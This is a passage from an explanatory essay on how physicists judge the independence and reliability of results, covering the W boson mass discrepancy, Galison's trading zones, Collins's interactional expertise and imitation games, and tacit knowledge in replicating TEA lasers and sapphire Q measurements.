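If two results have uncertainties of 180 and 200 ppb, the less precise one gets a weight of 16% when the correlation r between them is 0.85, zero when r is 0.90 and −45% when r is 0.95. Nobody knows the correlations between systematic errors accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

Agreement between the seven results did not reveal the detector problem that later led the collaboration to correct its first two publications. Analysts had noticed a small unexplained drift whose size depended on the reconstruction method. They traced the difference between methods to how some programs handled overlapping positrons. The drift common to all the methods came from the hardware. Each positron briefly drained a power supply, which weakened the detector's response to the next one. Physicists confirmed this by firing lasers at the crystals.

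A separate experiment can help check a result because its hardware may have different problems. The first Fermilab result agreed with the earlier Brookhaven measurement to within 0.6 sigma, according to *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2025). But Fermilab had reused Brookhaven's magnet and basic technique, so an error from either could affect both results. An experiment planned at J-PARC, an accelerator center in Japan, would be a more independent check.

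### ATLAS and CMS as rivals

Two experiments are more independent if they have separate code, calibrations, simulations and people. ATLAS and CMS write their own reconstruction programs and calibrate their own detectors, which use different technologies. Junk and Lyons consider two different detectors a better investment than two identical ones, because a technology that works well for one measurement may be weak for another.

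The collaborations also compete. They keep results confidential until they release them, so each needs its own statistics committee. Members can be wary of statistical advice from a rival, which might benefit from persuading them to report larger uncertainties. But journal referees often belong to a rival collaboration, and they have both the expertise and a motive to find mistakes.

ATLAS and CMS still share the same beams, the Geant4 toolkit for simulating their detectors, and many of the programs that simulate collisions. They also both calibrate with the Z boson, so an error in its accepted mass could shift both of their Higgs masses in the same direction. This risk is small because the Z mass is known to about 22 parts per million. An error of that size would shift the Higgs mass by less than 3 MeV (million electronvolts), while the latest CMS value has an uncertainty of 88 MeV. It is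 harder to put a number on mistakes that physicists might share because they learned the same methods.

Teams within one collaboration usually share calibrations too, which makes them weaker checks on one another. But Junk and Lyons point out that because a calibration group works for everyone, an analyst who hopes for a particular result can't unconsciously adjust the calibration to get it.

Rival experiments can also agree by chance. On December 15, 2015, ATLAS and CMS presented their first searches for new particles in collisions at a higher energy than before. Both had found more photon pairs with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson, than expected. No known particle could explain this. The excess was 3.6 sigma at ATLAS and 2.6 sigma at CMS. Adjusting for the wide range of masses searched reduced the significance to about 2.0 sigma at ATLAS and less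 than 1.2 sigma at CMS.

The coincidence in mass made the two bumps look more convincing together. Background alone had a 2.3% chance of producing a bump as strong as the ATLAS one somewhere in the range. If CMS had looked only at the mass where ATLAS saw its bump, background alone would have had about a 0.47% chance of producing a 2.6 sigma bump there. Multiplying these chances gives roughly 1 in 9,000, or 3.7 sigma, well short of five sigma. Even that combined result is less surprising than it sounds, because the two collaborations search for many kinds of particles every year.

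Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle might be. By August 2016, ATLAS had nearly five times as much data. The significance of a real signal grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so a real signal at 3.6 sigma should have grown to nearly 8 sigma. Instead, the excess disappeared in both experiments. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, and chance is enough to explain the original excess.

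Agreement among more experiments doesn't always make a result more reliable. Junk and Lyons describe the search for the Θ⁺, a supposed particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. Four experiments reported evidence for it in 2003, at 4 to 5 sigma, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Other experiments, many with far more data, found no sign of it. One of the original groups repeated its measurement with the same reaction and beam energy, collected many more events and did not find the particle. Physicists concluded that it doesn't exist. Possible explanations for the positive results include poor background estimates and choosing which events to include after seeing the data.

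### The mass of the W boson

The W boson helps carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In April 2022 CDF, which had taken data at Fermilab's Tevatron collider until 2011, reported a W mass of 80.4335 ± 0.0094 GeV. The Standard Model predicts 80.357 ± 0.006 GeV. In 2024 CMS measured 80.3602 ± 0.0099 GeV, close to the prediction. The two measurements differ by 0.073 GeV, or 5.4 sigma if their errors are independent. The CDF physicist Ashutosh Kotwal told Duke Today in *Weighing in on a Puzzling Particle Heavyweight* (2025) that the two teams can't both be right.

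The masses in this table are from *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026). LEP was an earlier collider at CERN, and D0 was the other large Tevatron experiment. The J/ψ is a particle containing a charm quark and its antiquark.

| Experiment | Particles in the beams | Main calibration | W mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP experiments | Electrons and positrons | Beam energy | 80.376 ± 0.033 |
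| D0 | Protons and antiprotons | Z mass | 80.383 ± 0.023 |
| ATLAS | Protons | Z mass | 80.3665 ± 0.0159 |
| LHCb | Protons | Z mass | 80.354 ± 0.032 |
| CMS | Protons | J/ψ mass | 80.3602 ± 0.0099 |
| CDF | Protons and antiprotons | J/ψ mass | 80.4335 ± 0.0094 |

Experts from the hadron-collider experiments have formed a working group to compare their measurements of the W boson's mass using the same theory and parton distribution functions. Compared this way, CDF's value is 80.432 ± 0.016 GeV, almost four sigma from the others, according to Fischer and colleagues. In 2023 the group calculated that, if all the measurements were sound, there was a 0.5% chance that they would disagree at least as much as they did. That probability fell to 0.06% in the group's May 2026 update, which includes the CMS result and a more precise one from ATLAS. When CDF is excluded, the probability is 96.9%. The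 current world average, 80.3625 ± 0.0077 GeV, therefore leaves CDF out.

This is a reasonable choice, but the agreement of five results against one is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five also depend on PDFs and related theory. The fifth, from LEP, doesn't need PDFs, because LEP collided electrons and positrons, which aren't made of quarks and gluons. It would be an ideal independent check if it were more precise, but it is only 1.7 sigma below CDF. The five results also agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only about 3% of the time. This could be luck, but it could also mean that the uncertainties are too cautious or that the group has underestimated errors the results share.

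Nobody had located the cause of the disagreement by mid-2026, though physicists have examined several possibilities:

- **Calibration.** *The precision measurement of the W boson mass* (2024) argues that calibrating only with the Z boson may be unreliable at this precision, because the Z is 11 GeV heavier than the W. This can't be the whole explanation, since CMS calibrated mainly with the J/ψ and still agrees with the experiments that used the Z.
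- **Detector wires.** CDF tracked particles with 30,240 wires in a large chamber. Kotwal checked whether they could have been slightly out of place and found that all possible shifts were too small to matter. This is an audit by a member of the original team, so it isn't an independent check.
- **Background from Z bosons.** If a detector misses one of the two muons from a Z decay, the event can look like a W decay. Such events make up 7.37% of CDF's muon sample but only 0.134% of its electron sample. Boonekamp, Schott and Wang (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainties on the Z Boson Background*, found that errors in modeling them could shift the mass from the muon sample by up to 8 MeV, far less than the discrepancy.
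- **Extra interactions.** Two pairs of quarks or gluons can interact in one collision. *Double Parton Scattering Effects on the Measurement of the W-Boson Mass* (2024) estimates that this could have raised CDF's value by about 60 MeV, though the size depends on an assumed energy threshold. The same effect should appear if someone measures the Z mass by treating one of its two leptons as invisible, so physicists could test the idea with existing Tevatron data.

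CDF's earlier result, from about a quarter of the data, was 80.387 ± 0.019 GeV. Better parton distribution functions and track reconstruction later raised it by 13.5 MeV. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) attributes most of the remaining difference between the old and new CDF results to the muon data. It suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data may settle the matter.

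### What duplication costs

Both options would take a lot of work. CDF's measurement took ten years, including four spent reconstructing the paths of particles. The core CMS group had 30 members from 10 institutions, according to IFLScience. Physics World reports that a participating team from MIT joined in earnest at the end of 2020. CMS also ran a separate analysis to check its theoretical assumptions, according to Fermilab. A team may have to give up some checks to keep the work manageable. CMS used only muons and one measured quantity, while CDF used electrons and muons and three quantities. Boonekamp and colleagues warn that this leaves CMS with fewer ways to test its result internally.

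A reanalysis would also bring less credit than a discovery, and it would need people who understand an old detector. D0 recorded the same kind of collisions as CDF at the Tevatron, but used only about half of its data from the accelerator's second run to measure the W mass. Boonekamp and colleagues report that there are no plans to analyze the rest.

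## How specialists from different fields work together

The people who build a detector, those who analyze its data and those who predict what it should record have different training, and they often mean different things by the same word. They still have to pass results to one another. The historian of science Peter Galison studied how they do this in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle physics and its instruments. *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from the book, argues that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders form separate subcultures and coordinate their work locally without agreeing on what their terms mean.

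Each subculture has its own journals and conferences, and students usually train for only one. Physicists admire Enrico Fermi partly because he contributed to both theory and experiment, which few have done since. The subcultures also change at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison thinks changing at different times keeps physics stable, much as staggered joints strengthen a brick wall.

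Galison draws on anthropology to explain how specialists from different fields cooperate. He uses the term "trading zone" for a setting in which groups with different concepts cooperate through a limited shared language. In Colombia, for example, some peasants believed that if a godparent held a banknote during a baptism, the note would receive the blessing instead of the child, and would come back with more money after its owner spent it. The local landowners thought of money as neutral capital. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because buyer and seller only had to agree on the exchange.

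In the early 1900s, physicists who disagreed about the mass of the electron still agreed on how to test their theories. Max Abraham took the electron to be a rigid charged sphere whose mass came from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Albert Einstein started instead from what clocks and rulers measure. All three accepted Walter Kaufmann's test, which deflected fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. At 80% of the speed of light, an electron resists a sideways push 1.47 times as much as a slow one according to Abraham's theory, and 1.67 times as much according to both Lorentz's and Einstein's. When Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin," meaning that he was at a loss. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment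 properly but accepted that it was relevant. Because Lorentz and Einstein predicted the same deflection, however, no such measurement could settle which of them was right about what mass is.

### Jargon, pidgin and creole

Galison uses three terms from linguistics for the languages that form in trading zones. A jargon is a handful of terms that both groups use. A pidgin is a simplified language that combines parts of at least two others and has enough grammar for a limited purpose, such as trade. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea spoke a simplified form of their language with trading partners. Under British rule, police who were often not native speakers adopted and extended it, and people eventually used this "Police Motu" for radio programs. Other pidgins disappear, as some mixtures of Korean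 and English from the Korean War did when the fighting stopped.

Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, describes a trading zone between mathematicians and string theorists that began with a disagreement over one number. Mathematicians had long tried to count the curves of each degree on a particular geometric space, and had found 2,875 of degree one and 609,250 of degree two. Around 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer to count those of degree three and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, who describe particles as tiny vibrating strings, got 317,206,375 by methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible. The Norwegians then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' number. Because the two methods had so little in common, this agreement was strong evidence for both of them. The two groups later wrote papers and organized conferences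 together.

A textbook by the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell is closer to a pidgin. The first volume, for experimenters, gives rules for calculating how likely a process is: draw certain diagrams, write down a factor for each part, then multiply and integrate. Most of the proofs are in the second volume, for theorists. Galison points out that even the central symbol, ψ, has a different meaning in each volume. It describes a single particle in the first and stands for a field that can create and destroy particles in the second. Readers of either volume can calculate how light scatters off electrons, and an experimenter needs only the answer to compare with data.

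### Radar

Before the Second World War, American theoretical physicists had much higher standing than radio engineers and little reason to work with them. In late 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up the Radiation Laboratory to develop radar. Its first members shared one room, which had a section for each part of a radar set. An engineer who had recorded sound for the film studio MGM worked in one corner with two physicists. One experimenter wrote that people had to work side by side, because seminars left out too much detail and colleagues didn't read written reports. By the end of the war the laboratory employed 3,900 people.

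Radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component. Such components radiated energy away, so engineers' usual methods for calculating circuits failed. Physicists could describe microwaves in a metal pipe with Maxwell's equations, the general theory of electricity and magnetism, but these were too hard to solve again for every bend and obstacle. The theorist Julian Schwinger turned to an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. Engineers already used it to model a loudspeaker as a circuit of simple electrical parts that gave the same output for the same input.

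Suppose a thin metal plate partly blocks the pipe. The field near the plate is complicated, but farther away only the reflected and transmitted waves matter, so an engineer can replace the plate with an imaginary component of strength b. If nothing absorbs energy and there are no other obstacles, the plate reflects a fraction b²/(4 + b²) of the power, which is a fifth when b = 1. A physicist has to work out b from the field equations, but the engineer can then use it without knowing those equations.

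After the war Schwinger took a similar approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Nobody could calculate what happens at arbitrarily high energies, so he absorbed those effects into a few parameters and calculated only what experiments could measure. Schwinger later said his radar work had led him to this method, called renormalization. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who developed a similar theory, also said his radar work in Japan had helped. These are recollections, but the radar and quantum methods are similar enough to make them believable.

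*Image and Logic* has also influenced research on management. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* argues that such projects practically have to create a shared language. Like *Image and Logic*, it draws on the Radiation Laboratory, but one wartime laboratory isn't enough evidence for a general rule about large projects.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* traces another shared language, which grew out of nuclear weapons design, from the 1940s to the 1960s. Designers at Los Alamos had to know how neutrons spread through uranium or plutonium. A nucleus may deflect a neutron, absorb it, or split and release more neutrons. The designers knew the probability of each outcome, but the equations for the whole process were unsolvable, and no experiment could follow it in enough detail. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others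 had a computer choose outcomes at random for a sample of neutrons and count the results. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino. In 1948 and 1949, the early computer ENIAC ran at least four batches of these fission simulations.

Metropolis and Ulam illustrated the idea with a region inside a 20-dimensional cube. Dividing each side of the cube into ten parts gives 10²⁰ small cubes, far too many to check. But a researcher can pick 10,000 of them at random and estimate the region's volume from the fraction that lie inside it. If the region fills 30% of the cube, the uncertainty of this estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000), or about half a percentage point, regardless of the number of dimensions.

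People who used the Monte Carlo method disagreed about what it was. The chemist Gilbert King considered how dye spreads along a thin tube. For each molecule, the computer in effect flips a coin and moves the molecule one step right for heads or left for tails. After 100 flips, a typical molecule is √100 = 10 steps from where it started, and many molecules together form a bell-shaped curve close to the one the standard diffusion equation gives. Because molecules really do move at random, King thought the coin flips were closer to nature and the equation was only an approximation. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called Monte Carlo "a last-ditch resource" in 1954. Others questioned whether a computer could produce random numbers at all. Von Neumann admitted that a formula that computes each ten-digit number from the previous one must start repeating after at most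 10¹⁰ numbers.

Chemists, bomb designers and statisticians worked together on the Monte Carlo method without first agreeing on what randomness is. At conferences, they learned the same recipes for generating usable random numbers and reducing the scatter in their results. Galison calls the method a creole because by the 1960s it had its own journals and experts, and someone could spend a career on it. ATLAS and CMS now use Monte Carlo programs to simulate collisions. A shared method makes cooperation easier even if it is unsound, so other checks have to establish that the simulations are right.

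### Weaknesses of the comparison

The word "trade" suggests a voluntary exchange between equals, and Galison takes seriously the objection that it hides differences in power. Some pidgins arose because a dominant group withheld its full language, and Police Motu spread through colonial policing. Galison replies that unequal groups still influence each other. Physicists controlled the radar program, but the engineers' way of calculating changed the physicists' most abstract theory. Some linguists have found that the weaker group often supplies a pidgin's grammar and the stronger group its vocabulary. Galison suspects that, similarly, the engineers supplied the methods and the physicists the terms.

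This is good evidence that weaker groups can have influence, but it doesn't address who has to learn whose language or who gets the credit. The radio engineers did not share the Nobel Prizes that Schwinger and Tomonaga won for their theory.

Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, point out that the idea concentrates on the exchange itself and not on what happens to the knowledge afterward. This gap matters in a collaboration because a calibration group and an analysis team may agree that a correction factor is 0.995, and the team may then apply it to events the group never tested it on.

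A shared word can also hide different meanings. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories, released the first picture of a black hole in 2019. Four separate groups produced images to check that the bright ring was real, and members often described such results as robust. Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, explain that a result may be robust because different measurements agree or because it holds when a model's assumptions change. The second kind of robustness is weaker evidence if every version of the model contains the same approximation. One of the eight science working groups for the telescope's planned successor is made up of historians and philosophers, so that they can raise such points during the research.

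The comparison with language is also loose, because Galison counts diagrams, computer code and even electronic circuits as languages. He accepts that the idea applies only where groups differ in fairly stable ways. Unlike peoples who meet only to trade, theorists and experimenters have studied much of the same physics, so some of their coordination may come from that shared knowledge.

### Fluency without practice

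One person can learn to speak another group's language instead of developing a shared one. The sociologist Harry Collins did this with gravitational-wave physicists, whom he studied for many years. He and his Cardiff University colleague Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in its language without that ability. The typical case of contributory expertise is the ability to perform experiments in a specialized science, according to a review of their book *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008). Collins had earlier argued that much scientific knowledge is socially constructed, and *Spot the physicist*, in Physics World, suggests that the book could be a retreat from the more extreme versions of that view.

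People acquire interactional expertise by spending time with specialists and talking to them. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology on to a Brazilian one, according to a summary in Cardiff University's *Publications* list. The work required them to talk about steelmaking like experts. Ribeiro noticed that they also spent a lot of time close to the steelmaking, which probably made its language easier to learn.

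Reading papers can be a poor substitute for regular contact with specialists. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read scientific papers about the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it to stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Martin Weinel argues that Mbeki treated the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to a live debate, although mainstream scientists accepted that the drug worked. Someone who talked regularly with the specialists would have known how little weight they gave those papers.

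### Imitation games

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with a game in which a judge questions two hidden people and has to decide which one belongs to a certain group and which is pretending to. In *The imitation game*, the journalist Reisz (2017) recalls typing questions at a computer in Cardiff to find out which answers came from a man and which from a woman pretending to be one.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, used the imitation game to compare people who lacked an ability but differed in how much they had heard about it. Color-blind people, who hear others talk about color all their lives, pretended to have normal color vision. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note by ear alone, pretended to have it, but few people have much contact with anyone who does. The judges could not tell the color-blind people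 from those with normal color vision, but they did detect the people without perfect pitch. This fits the idea that people learn to talk like experts by talking with them. However, most color-blind people can see many colors, so some of their fluency may come from their own experience.

In another game, Collins pretended to be a gravitational-wave physicist and passed. *Nature* reported this in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges," according to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016).

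A pass means only that the judges failed to find a difference, and a small panel can easily miss one. Suppose ten judges each compare one pair of answers. If they were guessing, at least eight would be right 5.5% of the time and at least nine 1.1% of the time, so nine have to be right to rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard. If the pretender's answers do differ and each judge has a 70% chance of noticing, nine or more judges would be right only 15% of the time, and the pretender would pass the other 85%. With 100 judges, 59 correct answers would be enough, and judges with the same 70% chance would reach that number about 99% of the time. Collins and Evans later received a European grant of about €2.3 million for a larger project, which began in 2011. One of its early aims was to find out how many people they needed to get about the same results when they repeated the game in the same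 place.

Even with more judges, the gravitational-wave game would be weak evidence of how well other outsiders would do, because its only pretender had studied the field for years. It also left out mathematics, calculations and work with equipment. Galison finds the result persuasive but thinks Collins had learned the simplified language that physicists use in informal conversation. Galison compares it to a pidgin and insists that it isn't an inferior form of the technical language. Even so, a person who knows only this simplified language could discuss an analysis intelligently and still miss an error in the calculation.

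Collins has argued that such fluency involves real understanding. In one exercise, he read a passage of physics without working through the mathematics, then again with it, and compared the two experiences. He also asked physicists how closely they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that mathematics is essential to physics but that not every physicist has to be good at it. The missing mathematics therefore counts less against his view, although physicists who skip a derivation can often return to it if something looks wrong. A more demanding game would include an analysis with a mistake in it and compare how often pretenders and physicists find it.

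Philosophers and sociologists have also criticized the distinction between interactional and contributory expertise. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls it fruitful but finds inconsistencies and vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. This matters for a collaboration because a journalist who can discuss a calibration well may not be able to review it. Ribeiro, who had worked on the 2006 experiments, later published a critique with Lima, and Collins and Evans answered it in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016).

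### Managers, reviewers and spokespersons

Directors of large projects have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists in those fields have to accept those decisions. *They give you the keys and say "drive it"*, by Collins and Gary Sanders, a former project manager of LIGO, examines this problem through interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. According to Cardiff University, Collins and Sanders concluded that such managers rely on interactional expertise and on "referred expertise", which is experience from one field that helps in another. For example, someone who has built a particle detector can use what they learned about misleading prototypes and schedule delays when managing the construction of a gravitational-wave detector. Two interviews can show how managers understand their own work, but not whether managers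 with interactional expertise make better decisions.

Reviewers and spokespersons are often in the same position. A fluent reviewer can ask whether a correction applies to these events and notice an evasive answer. A spokesperson has to defend results from every part of the experiment. The astronomer who mediated between the specialties on the Herschel telescope had a similar role, and the ATLAS designers could question each other's plans because of their interlaced knowledge. Such people are especially useful where two parts of a project meet. They are much less likely to catch a specialist's sincere mistake, because the specialist's answers will sound right.

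Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman combined the two ideas in a scheme that sorts trading zones by whether people cooperate freely and whether their cultures merge.

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Inter-language: biochemistry grows out of biology and chemistry | Fractionated: interpreters and peer reviewers learn to talk to specialists |
| Coercion | Subversive: a dominant culture replaces another | Enforced: one group makes another work for it |

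In this scheme, Galison's creoles belong to only one of the four kinds of trading zone. In a fractionated zone, interactional expertise can replace a shared language. Groups can also cooperate through shared objects, such as the plants and animals that amateurs in California collected and professionals from different fields used in their own ways. A collaboration can contain several kinds of zone and move from one kind to another. For example, the war pushed physicists and engineers together at the Radiation Laboratory, but microwave electronics later became a field in which students could train from the start. At ATLAS and CMS, most specialists stay within their own specialties, so these collaborations are largely fractionated and depend on people who can talk across specialties.

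The scheme allows for inequality, which is often overlooked when collaboration is called "trade." It is cruder than Galison's historical accounts, though, because real projects often mix cooperation and coercion. ATLAS members, for example, choose to join but have to do service work to become authors.

### Whether a machine can become fluent

Collins's work on language also led him to claim that lacking a body need not keep a machine from learning to talk. The philosopher Evan Selinger challenged him to explain how anything without a body could become fluent in a language. Collins holds that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn it without that kind of body.

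Collins thinks machines lack social life. He has argued since *Artificial Experts* (1990) that much of what people know belongs to the community, and that they learn it by taking part in the community's life. In a 2007 article he wrote that "known and foreseeable machines do not have this capacity." He says pocket calculators succeed because people themselves do arithmetic in a machine-like way. Other machines work because people make up for what they lack. When he and Ribeiro made bread with and without a bread machine, they found that the machine copied only a few of a baker's actions and that its users supplied the rest.

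Language models are hard to reconcile with the claim that people become fluent in a specialty only by taking part in its social life. The models learn mostly from text and have never belonged to a laboratory, but they can discuss gravitational-wave detectors fluently and in detail. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that they can also do some of a specialist's work. If Collins's answers in 2006 were evidence of interactional expertise, then a model's answers should count too whenever specialists can't tell them from a colleague's. Collins could reply that the model has absorbed social life indirectly, through text written by members of many communities, but that would concede that a machine can become fluent without taking part. He could also say that the model only imitates understanding, but a critic could say the same about his own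 answers.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Mbeki's mistake was about which papers specialists took seriously, and specialists don't always write those judgments down. A model that has learned only from publications could make the same mistake. The mistake would come from a lack of access, so a collaboration could make it less likely by giving the model its internal notes, emails and recordings of meetings. To test the narrower claim, researchers could put a model in Collins's place, recruit about 100 working specialists as judges, and let them ask about unpublished opinions in the field.

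## Skills that written reports do not pass on

Even a complete archive of a collaboration's notes, emails and meetings would leave out its specialists' tacit knowledge, which is knowledge they use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and Collins has spent much of his career studying it in laboratories.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, perhaps to keep it secret or because they don't realize that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in that community's life. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) reports that laboratories sometimes can't pass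 on craft knowledge without exchanging staff, and that Collins classes this knowledge as collective. Collins's two best-known cases don't fit the collective category well, because somebody could have told the laboratories much of what they lacked.

### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. Above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, an electric discharge usually collapses into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defense laboratory solved this by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It first ran this transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970.

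*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to: a defense laboratory he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Building a TEA laser was a small project rather than big science. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

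None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving for a long period. Two attempts to learn from go-betweens who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed, so interactional expertise could not replace practice here.

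Part of the missing knowledge concerned inductance, a circuit's opposition to changes in current. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows what a wire connects but not how long it should be. With inductance L and capacitance C, the current takes roughly (π/2)√(LC) to reach its peak. In an invented example with a 20-nanofarad capacitor and a lead with an inductance of 1 microhenry per meter, the current peaks after about 70 nanoseconds with 10 cm of lead and about 220 nanoseconds with a full meter. The slower rise gives an arc more time to form.

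The people with working lasers did not always know what made the lasers work. Only his earlier experience allowed a member of the Canadian laboratory to notice that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the later version worked. That laser did not meet the condition of part-by-part understanding, though anyone could tell whether it was producing a beam.

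Written instructions could also make building the laser look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

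Some of the difficulty came from deliberate concealment. The British universities saw each other as competitors, so they let visitors look around but volunteered little. One scientist told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. Even so, the American team that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know whether the team had succeeded. The study therefore shows that the usual kind of paper was not enough, but leaves open whether a better document would have been.

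### Lard, silk and sapphire

A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. The crystal loses a fraction 2π/Q of its energy with each vibration. From around 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, a loss of about one part in 64 million per vibration. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors were interested because mirrors with a high Q add less noise to the measurement. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the result, but nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999.

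Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how the Glasgow group finally succeeded. To measure Q, they hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, made it vibrate about 40,000 times a second, and used a laser to watch the vibration fade. The vibration halves in 0.69 × Q/(π × frequency) seconds, which is about 37 minutes for the best Moscow value of Q and under 5 minutes for the best Western one. The article mistakenly gives such times as "tens of years" because it treats Q as a number of seconds. The working paper of the same title, Collins (2000), does not contain this mistake.

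Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (everything else)

If a crystal has a true Q of 4 × 10⁸ and the reading is 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the lost energy is escaping through the apparatus. Poor technique therefore lowers the measured Q, and it is hard to get a reading that is too high by accident. This was a good reason to take the Moscow figure seriously, but Western physicists could not rule out that Moscow had special crystals, and some doubted the result.

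In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after a week's work, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

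Collins's account makes it possible to compare what the Glasgow group had been doing with what Checkhov did.

| | Glasgow at first | Checkhov | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Moscow had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower Qs |
| Grease | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own nose or ear | With too little, the thread sticks and slips; with too much, the crystal wobbles |
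| Length of thread | As in a full-size detector | As short as possible | A short thread is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency |
| Pumping out air | About two and a half hours per run | About half that | A moderate vacuum is enough for trial runs |
| Repeated low readings | Accepted after a morning | Kept making tiny changes for days | A steady reading can still be too low |

Some of this was already in print in a book that Braginsky and two colleagues published in English in 1985. It recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also shows a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily have taken the drawing for a simplified diagram. The group could not learn from the book how much fat to use. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. The group also learned that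 only some people's skin produced suitable grease, so they recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

Collins concludes that the groups had focused on different variables, that some things had to be shown, and that people did some important things without realizing they mattered. He found no sign of the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, such as the ability to speak one's own language, because both groups already shared the general culture of physics.

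Both the crystal and the technique had changed before the 1999 success, but technique is the better explanation. The group got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, and one member later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Visits weren't essential, though, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently matched the Russian results, using tungsten wire. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retells the story, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot."

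The Glasgow group kept going through months of failure because watching Checkhov work had convinced them that he was careful and honest. Collins concludes that trust can lead to successful replication as well as result from it. Relying on trust was fairly safe with sapphire, because a high reading is very hard to produce by mistake, but it would be much riskier in an experiment where mistakes can look like success.

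### Joseph Weber and the experimenter's regress

A TEA laser is easy to test because its beam can make the laboratory wall smoke. In 1972, after visiting laboratories that were looking for gravitational waves, Collins realized that their detectors had no such test.

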